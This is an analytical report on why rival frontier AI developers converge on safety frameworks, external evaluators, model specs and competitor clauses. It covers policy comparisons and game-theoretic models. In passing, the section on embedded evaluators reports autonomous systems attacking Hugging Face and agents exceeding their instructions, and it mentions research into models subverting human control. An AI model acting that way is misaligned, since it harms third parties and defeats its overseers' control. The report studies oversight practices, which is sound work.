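# How Competing Frontier AI Developers Come to Share Safety Practices

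## Why rival companies end up with similar safety practices

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The few frontier developers compete hard for the same customers and staff, yet many of them handle the dangers of their products in similar ways. Most of those with a published safety policy assess whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. Most also protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and set conditions under which they would hold a model back. Sociologists and economists studied this kind of similarity in hospitals, banks and chemical firms long before anyone trained a large AI model, and their explanations are a natural place to start.

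### The companies

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the contest at the frontier as largely among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia also build their own models. China has no comparably small group of leaders. The Chinese developers best known abroad are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and at least half a dozen others, including the food-delivery company Meituan, also maintain their own families of models.

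Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long such models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap had looked smaller in October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis then gave it 55 points on its index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Alibaba, Zhipu, OpenAI and Google all released new models in November, according to *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly survey from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

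There are three frontier developers if one counts only the leaders, seven if one includes the other American companies, and around twenty if one also includes the Chinese companies. The number matters because most arguments about why rivals cooperate depend on how many rivals there are.

### Frameworks, floors and blind spots

A best practice is a method that most informed people in an industry accept as the one to follow, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. Driving instructors long taught learners to hold the wheel at ten and two o'clock, and that was best practice at the time. Many now teach nine and three, partly because of airbags.

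The main safety practice that competing developers share is the frontier safety framework, a published policy on how a developer will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, decided in advance, that call for stronger protections. For example, a model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's policy then requires safeguards to lower the risk, such as filters on the model's answers or better protection of its weights.

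Twelve companies had published such frameworks by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The twelve include all seven American companies above but no Chinese companies.

The floor is the weakest level of safety practice found among the frontier developers. METR's comparison gives a rough idea of the floor on paper for companies with a framework. Of the nine elements it covers, only three appear in all twelve documents: safeguards on released models, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eight companies set conditions for halting development. Seven commit to testing for a model's full capabilities, and without that commitment a company can pass its own tests by making little effort to draw those capabilities out. These are counts of written commitments,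 and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

A blind spot is a hazard that a developer's methods do not look for or cannot detect. In METR's comparison of twelve policies, eleven name biological weapons among the risks they cover, but only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's name the manipulation of people, so some of the other companies may have a gap there. Comparing policies cannot reveal the worst gaps, which are hazards that nobody thought of, because no policy mentions them.

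### Three sources of likeness

The classic explanation of why organisations grow alike comes from *The iron cage revisited* (2000), a reprint of a 1983 article by the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell. It argues that once a set of organisations has formed a recognisable field, the people running them paradoxically make them more similar by trying to change them. Each manager responds sensibly to uncertainty and constraint, and together these responses make the organisations more alike. A field is wider than an industry and includes suppliers, customers and regulators as well as competitors, so pressure can come from any of them.

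DiMaggio and Powell name three processes that make organisations more alike. The coercive process is pressure from those with power over the organisation, such as a legislature or a customer it depends on. California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, is an example. In the mimetic process, when nobody knows what works, managers copy someone who seems to know. Rivals did this when they wrote their own frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023. The normative process works through professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them to each employer. A specialist in testing models for dangerous abilities will tend to build similar tests at every developer they work for.

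In *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, Heugens and Lander (2007) pooled the quantitative studies that this theory had inspired and found strong support for imitation, but only mixed support for coercion and professional norms. Conforming tended to bring symbolic gains, such as public endorsement and a better reputation, but not substantive ones, such as lower costs or a higher share price, which suggests that a company can benefit from resembling its peers without performing better. Because they measured business success, their result does not show whether conforming firms had fewer accidents.

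Heugens and Lander distinguish between features that spread because they make organisations more efficient and features that spread because they make organisations look proper to outsiders. A safety practice that spreads because it improves efficiency probably deserves to, but one that spreads for the sake of appearances may be useless. Outsiders would see much the same pattern of adoption in either case.

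*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild, 1996), a study of how firms choose investment bankers, distinguishes between copying what is common, copying what certain kinds of firm do, and copying what appears to have worked. The last is the best of the three, but it is often impossible for catastrophic risks. A developer that screens its model for help with bioweapons and then sees no attack cannot tell whether the screening stopped one or nobody tried. Developers can then only copy what most others do or what the most admired company does. Some safeguards, though, can be compared by their results. If testers can break through one company's filter in an hour but need a week for another's, other developers can copy the stronger filter.

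Companies with similar written policies may still behave differently. Researchers in this tradition use the term decoupling for cases where an organisation adopts a policy on paper but leaves its daily practice unchanged. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling* treats this as a central claim of the theory, alongside the claim that organisations converge. The same review explains that similarity is a possible result of practices spreading, and that many researchers had wrongly treated it as the cause. Two companies with matching frameworks may have copied each other, answered to the same law, or hired from the same small pool of specialists, and the match alone does not show which.

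### Why it helps to be few

Copying explains how a practice spreads once it exists, but somebody has to pay to develop it first. Economists call a safety method that everyone can use a public good, because even those who paid nothing benefit from it. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to do the work, which is known as the free rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume on how group size affects this problem. Hume argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

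The economist Mancur Olson turned this into a general theory in 1965. He argued that self-interested people will not act for their common interest "unless the number of individuals in a group is quite small" (quoted in Ostrom), or unless something forces or rewards them individually. *collective action* (Olson, 2008) sets out the arithmetic for groups of identical members. If a good is worth B to a group of n members, each gets B/n, so a member will pay the full cost C alone only if B/n is greater than C.

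In a hypothetical case, a test for a new hazard costs $20 million to develop and would save the industry $90 million, spread evenly among the companies. With three companies, each saves $30 million, so any one of them gains by developing the test even if the other two contribute nothing. With ten, each saves $9 million, so none will develop the test alone. The ten can still agree to split the cost at $2 million each, and in a group that small each can see that its refusal might prevent the agreement. In a group of a million, no single refusal would make a noticeable difference, so there would be no point in bargaining.

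Real companies differ, and Olson calls the result in such groups the "exploitation of the great by the small". The member that wants a shared good most will provide some of it even if the others contribute nothing, and once the others have it, they have little reason to add more. On this account, one would expect the largest developers to pay for most new safety methods and the smaller ones to borrow them.

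This is only partly reassuring. Olson points out that, by the same logic, a few large firms can collude on prices more easily, so competition authorities have reason to be wary when such firms meet. Paying for a test is also easier than holding back a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes goods that people produce by giving up resources from goods they produce by restraining themselves. A company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that does not, and the loss grows with its rivals' success. Small numbers should therefore do more to help developers share tests than to help them pause together.

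Each developer also has a reason to care what its rivals do, even those it would like to see fail. King, Lenox and Barnett argued in 2002 that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons", because outsiders who cannot tell careful firms from careless ones judge them all by the latest accident. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) gathers the evidence. After one company recalled a drug, the shares of fifty rivals fell by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that had made them. Regulators can also penalise a whole industry deliberately. The US government could not establish who had filled America's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. The founding chairman of the nuclear industry's safety institute said of plant operators after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, "Each licensee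 is a hostage of each other licensee."

Barnett and King then tested the idea on 735 firms with chemical operations and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. They measured how far other firms' share prices departed from their expected course in the days after each accident. The harm to those prices grew after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in India killed thousands, and shrank once the industry had set up a joint safety programme. The programme may not have made plants safer, since earlier studies that Barnett and King cite found that its members cut pollution no faster than other firms. A shared reputation therefore gives rivals a motive to act together, but their joint efforts may improve their public image more than their safety.

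*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* (Fauchart and Cowan, 2014) argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, one whose level depends on the worst contributor. Similarly, when several landowners maintain a sea wall, raising the highest stretch helps no one while the lowest stays where it is. If AI developers share a reputation of this kind, the leaders have a selfish interest in raising the lowest safety standards in the industry. This is harder than Olson's arithmetic implies, because one company that does not care can hold down the reputation of the whole group, even if the group has only seven members rather than twenty.

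### From one company's trial to everyone's duty

Together, these forces tend to take a practice through similar stages. One firm tries it, others copy it, someone writes down what the copies have in common, and eventually customers, courts or legislators come to expect or require it.

Frontier safety frameworks went from a proposal to a legal requirement in some places in about two years. METR proposed the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published its policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. That August, METR published the first edition of its comparison, which drew from a handful of frameworks a list of common elements that any newcomer could follow. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI later committed its signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can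 do, which is the official version of capability thresholds. California required large developers by law to publish a framework.

Different forces dominate at different stages as a safety practice spreads. The first firm needs a reason to take on the burden, and by Olson's argument a large firm with a lot at stake has one. Most later adopters imitate earlier ones. Coercion comes late, when the content of the practice is largely settled, so legislators tend to inherit whatever the early adopters happened to choose, including anything they overlooked. Some practices remain voluntary agreements without becoming legal duties, such as the agreement among member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

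### Two hypotheses

This convergence could improve safety by raising minimum standards. Companies that would have done little on their own would adopt methods that better-resourced rivals worked out, and the law would then hold them to those methods. Convergence could also spread blind spots, because companies that use the same tests miss the same problems. The result would be correlated failures, in which a shared cause makes several companies fail together more often than they would by chance.

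Sharing a safety practice can improve every company's testing and still make it more likely that all of them miss the same hazard. Suppose three developers each use a different method to look for a hazard, each method misses it 20 percent of the time, and the misses are independent. All three then miss it 0.8 percent of the time. If they all switch to a single better method that misses it 10 percent of the time, each company is less likely to miss the hazard. But when that method fails, it fails for all three, so the chance that nobody notices the hazard rises from 0.8 percent to 10 percent.

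Whether that is a bad trade depends on the hazard. If one careless release is enough to cause a disaster, the shared method is safer, because the chance that at least one developer misses the problem is 10 percent, compared with about 49 percent under separate methods. If instead the first company to notice the problem would warn the others in time, and they would listen, separate methods are much safer.

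## Copying published safety policies

Frontier safety frameworks are the easiest shared practice to trace from one company to the next because the documents are public. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its own that December. Google DeepMind published its version in May 2024, days before governments and AI companies met at a summit in Seoul.

### From three policies to twelve

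At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had a detailed one, according to METR (2024). METR counted twelve published policies in March 2025, just after the deadline, and the same number that December.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty, so eight had not delivered. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of what each company has published, treats two of the eight as partial cases. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. The other six had published nothing comparable. They were Mistral in France, Inflection in the United States, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and three Chinese companies, Zhipu,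 MiniMax and 01.AI.

The December 2025 figure is a year old. The number of developers with published frameworks is probably now twelve or slightly higher, because California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026 and makes it hard for large American developers to drop theirs. But the texts keep changing. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic rewrote in 2026.

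### What the policies have in common

METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements, with these results:

| Element | Policies that include it | Companies whose policies lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
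| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing for full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | none |

METR checked twelve policies for nine elements each and found 89 of a possible 108, or about 82 percent. That figure slightly exaggerates how much the later companies copied, because METR first drew up its list in 2024 from what the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks had in common. Those three were therefore certain to contain all nine elements, which accounts for 27 of the 89. The nine later policies contain 62 of a possible 81, about 77 percent. The count also leaves out anything that a later company added.

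Copying was uneven. Meta, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 included every element that the first three had. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia account for thirteen of the nineteen omissions. The nine followers most often left out testing for full capabilities and conditions for halting development, either of which could prevent a release. All nine included a procedure for updating the policy, which costs almost nothing. Eight also promised to secure their model weights, which is expensive, but companies have commercial reasons to do so anyway.

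### Similar headings, different promises

Companies can mean very different things by what METR calls capability thresholds. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and nothing can reduce the risk. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Magic, a startup that builds coding models, gives illustrative danger levels and promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys a frontier model. xAI and Magic also rely heavily on benchmark scores, whereas Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because it considers the science too young for fixed numbers.

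Developers set different thresholds even for biological weapons, the most widely shared concern. Anthropic's version 2.2 set its lower threshold at significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. G42 watches for help to someone with only introductory biology. Microsoft's "high" grade covers meaningful help to a moderately skilled person with a known weapon, or to an expert with a new one. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. The baseline matters because if a company compared its new model with those its rivals already sold, every release would look like a small step, and perhaps none would ever cross the threshold.

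The lists of threats differ too. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, is the only company that leaves out biological weapons. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Six of the twelve policies cover AI that automates AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI list misalignment or loss of control as a category, although Magic and Microsoft cover closely related forms of autonomy.

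### What a follower gains from a published policy

Anthropic had to decide on its own which model abilities to watch, where to set each threshold and who could stop a release. Every later company could start from a finished document and change the parts that did not suit it. METR reduced the work further by writing example drafts, including one for companies that have not yet reached the frontier, and by offering to help developers. The Frontier Model Forum published its own list of components for such policies.

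A published policy also shows that a company can operate under one. In September 2023, Anthropic tied its releases to the results of safety tests, and it went on releasing competitive models. This made it harder for a sceptical executive to argue that no business would make such a commitment.

Published policies also help staff and critics. An employee who wants more caution can ask why the company lacks a commitment that a rival has made, and an outsider can compare the two policies line by line. This works best when the rival's commitment is specific, because it is much harder to show that a competitor's "appropriate safeguards" are better than to point out that it has conditions for halting development.

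AI developers rarely publish the judgement behind their safety policies, so a company that copies a rival's policy usually cannot copy that judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A company can therefore copy a rival's promise to test for some danger without knowing whether the rival's test works.

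### Copying or a common cause

Similar wording or structure in two safety policies suggests copying when the choice was arbitrary, since two developers could each reach a well-reasoned choice alone. Amazon sets "Critical Capability Thresholds", which resemble the "Critical Capability Levels" Google DeepMind had set earlier. Microsoft grades each "tracked capability" as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI's first framework graded its tracked categories on the same scale. That scale is common in computer security, so the second match is weaker evidence of copying than it might seem. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI and could have learned about the framework directly rather than from the published version.

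The first three policies came out over eight months with no common deadline, which is consistent with imitation or with encouragement from METR. Most of the other nine appeared within weeks of the Paris summit, and METR's count then did not change for the rest of 2025. This later timing looks much more like companies meeting a deadline than a practice spreading gradually from rival to rival.

The Seoul commitments determined some of the content of companies' safety policies as well as the deadline for publishing them. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds, which is roughly what the three existing policies already required. A company could therefore copy the leaders by keeping its Seoul promises, without reading their policies. But the deadline was not enough by itself, since eight companies accepted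 it and published no comparable framework.

The Seoul summit most likely determined when most companies wrote a framework, while the first three policies shaped what went into it. METR's influence is harder to separate from either, because it proposed the idea, compared the results and handed out drafts.

### Evaluators inside the company

A newer practice spread quickly in 2026. Outside evaluators had often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not the others did. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge in response, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

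Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot block publication but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions are justified.

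These terms were very different from those of METR's earlier work for the same company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on an internal report from Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it did not use that right or redact anything.

OpenAI's version came a month after Anthropic's and differed a good deal. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes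 a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests.

OpenAI kept Anthropic's basic idea, one of Anthropic's evaluators, and a right for evaluators to tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions, but it gave evaluators less access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the evaluator's access as "not comparable" to that of an employee, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of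 the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI's version has some strengths of its own. Four organisations looking for different things may catch problems that one would miss. Transluce's complete, unredacted findings will also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it hopes to help establish best practices. That is broadly fair, although Anthropic had announced its own terms a month earlier. Evaluators also have a general standard for their working conditions, AEF-1, which Transluce will use when it documents the pilot. Because Altman had promised employee-like access, critics could quote him and list what was missing.

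Besides copying, the developers' shared practices had several common causes. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same METR exercise on the risks from AI agents inside their companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Autonomous systems built by OpenAI then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and reports of other agents exceeding their instructions followed. The evaluator Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on September 29, that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

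These pressures explain why both companies wanted outsiders on site by autumn, but not why Altman responded directly to Amodei by promising the same kind of access. Altman's pledge looks like imitation, but the programme that followed seems more like a response to the Accord, which asked for less. OpenAI presented the programme that way, citing the Accord and leaving out Altman's pledge, as Mowshowitz notes.

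People disagree about whether Anthropic's arrangement with METR was worth copying. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The last objection seems the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic's arrangement with METR is voluntary. Developers that copy the arrangement will also be able to revoke their evaluators' authority.

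Competition also limits what rivals can learn from the results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying these confidential details could help other developers move faster. METR remained free to share its main conclusions about risk. Other companies can therefore copy the arrangement and read METR's conclusions, but they see little of the evidence behind them.

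### Documents on how models should behave

Developers have also begun to publish model specifications, documents that describe how they intend their models to behave. In May 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a list of principles drawn partly from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. OpenAI published its Model Spec in May 2024 and released a revised version into the public domain in February 2025, so that anyone could reuse the text. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list with a much longer constitution, which it also put in the public domain.

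OpenAI adopted the practice of publishing a document on how its models should behave, but gave it a different form. The Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users in a chain of command, and illustrates many of its rules with examples. Anthropic's 2026 constitution relies more on explaining why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases.

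The new constitution also assigns different degrees of trust to Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. This resembles OpenAI's chain of command but is weak evidence of copying. Both companies sell their models to businesses that build products for other people, so they have to decide whose instructions take priority. The public-domain release is better evidence, because nothing about the product required it.

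Outside advisers probably influenced model specs less than they influenced safety frameworks. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish model specs even though little independent guidance exists for writing them. Early similarities are therefore more likely to come from companies reading each other's specs or solving the same problem separately. That may soon change, because the paper offers its own guidance, including a taxonomy of specs and advice on writing and implementing them. If developers adopt this guidance, later specs could become more alike even if no company copies a rival.

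## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

A frontier developer that adopts strict safeguards has to decide what to do if its rivals don't. The leading companies address this in their safety policies with competitor clauses, which make a company's own commitments depend on what its rivals do. Some clauses require a company to be more cautious when its rivals are careful, and others allow it to be less cautious when they aren't.

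### Anthropic's three scenarios

The most detailed clauses are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. It describes three scenarios, two of which concern only models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause.

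If Anthropic has built such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

A different promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make that same kind of argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own models until it does.

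The remaining clause, "general upleveling", covers individual safeguards at any level of capability. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay anything in the meantime. For example, if a rival's filter blocked more questions about bioweapons for the same money, Anthropic would have to try to catch up but could keep releasing models meanwhile.

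None of these clauses requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which may well be the most likely case. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei writing in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Clear leads should therefore be rare, and one careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise to match the careful ones.

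Each promise takes effect only on "clear" or "strong" evidence, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Without such evidence, the company is free to proceed or to stop, though it says that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

Anthropic set extra conditions for going ahead on the grounds that its models add little to a danger rivals have already created. If it judges the industry's risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, it must report how its abilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison influenced its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must both approve the decision.

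### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic described its earlier policies as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that these policies always included an exception. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, greatly widened the exception to cover any case where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

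Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on February 24, 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse as its own commitments, but moved model-weight security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves to its recommendations for the industry. It also dropped the language that implied a pause.

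Williams and Freund describe the result as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high standard and reserve the right to lower it if rivals fell short. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Both policies lead to the same standard when everyone knows what rivals are doing, but when nobody knows, the new policy leaves the weaker standard in place instead of the stricter one.

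Anthropic's main reason was that total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, Anthropic argues in the policy, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also been slow to act. And some of the strongest safeguards may be beyond any one company. The research institute RAND considers its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

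The argument against pausing is sound only if a careful company does more good by staying in the race than harm by speeding it up. Anthropic is poorly placed to judge this impartially, because its ability to keep selling its best models also depends on the answer.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, while a report in which it admitted high risk but justified release anyway would not get the same reaction. They also noted that many people had taken the old pledge as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. They added that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

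However, they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. The old rules also gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards. The new policy replaces the pledge with a requirement to report regularly on overall risk, including risk from some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They also welcomed the upleveling clause and encouraged other companies to copy it.

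Their largest worry about rivals was that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding any new reporting. Anthropic's two closest rivals had little need for that excuse, because they already had clauses that made their commitments depend on what competitors did.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a clause of this kind to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements for that type of risk. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

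Google DeepMind's version is looser. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do little for society unless all relevant developers adopt them. It adds that the company's adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar. It does not specify what a rival would have to do, how Google DeepMind would determine whether the rival had done it, or whether the public would be told.

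The dates suggest that companies may copy exceptions as readily as commitments. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, and both rivals had their own within six months. Anthropic also described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, a year after Google DeepMind did. But the companies all face the same competition, so each could have reached these positions on its own.

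OpenAI's clause protects against a downward spiral better than Google DeepMind's, because it requires OpenAI to give public notice and keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's. But it only covers weakening safeguards, not strengthening them. Of these clauses, only Anthropic's upleveling clause obliges a company to respond when a rival does better.

### When a promise to match rivals helps

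Whether such clauses make anyone safer depends on how much a company gains by being careless while its rival is careful. A game with two companies shows why. Each company chooses to be careful or careless, and each pair of numbers shows what the outcome is worth to the first company, then to the second.

| | Second firm careful | Second firm lax |
|---|---|---|
| First firm careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
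| First firm lax | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If its rival is careful, a firm gets 4 by being careful and 3 by being lax. If its rival is lax, it gets 0 by being careful and 2 by being lax. Each firm therefore does best by matching its rival, so both being careful and both being lax are stable outcomes. Both firms prefer the careful outcome, but they can still end up in the lax one, because a firm does better by being careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. A believable promise to be careful as long as the other firm is can raise both firms' estimates above that threshold.

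If the payoff for being lax against a careful rival rises from 3 to 5, a firm does better by being lax whatever its rival does, and the only stable outcome is for both to be lax and get 2 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses that name for the developers' situation. A promise to be careful is not enough here, because each firm gains by breaking it.

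Firms that face the same choice repeatedly can keep each other careful. Suppose each firm is careful until the other is lax, then is lax in every later round. A firm that cheats gains an extra 1 once and loses 2 in every later round. If the game has no fixed end, this threat deters cheating as long as the firms value each round at least a third as much as the one before. But each firm has to be able to see that the other has cheated. Anthropic made a similar point in June 2026, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. It argued that a pause would hold only if all the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down.

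It is hard to tell which game the developers are playing. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Both games would produce this pressure, since a lone careful firm gets 0 in either. The games differ in whether a company would abandon the slowdown once all its rivals had joined it, and no one has yet seen that tested.

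Companies may also be able to change the payoffs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. If recruits and customers raised the payoff for being the only careful firm from 0 to 2.5, being careful would be the better choice in the first game whatever the rival did. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change would still leave one of the two firms lax. Amodei's evidence comes from his own experience of hiring and concerns practices that rivals could adopt without giving up a model, so it tells us less about long delays.

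### Matching the best or the worst

With more than two companies, whether the clause ties them to the strongest or the weakest safeguards matters as much as the payoffs. If three developers have safeguards that rate 8, 6 and 4 on a common scale, all three end up at 8 when each promises to match the best, but at 4 when each relaxes to the level of the weakest.

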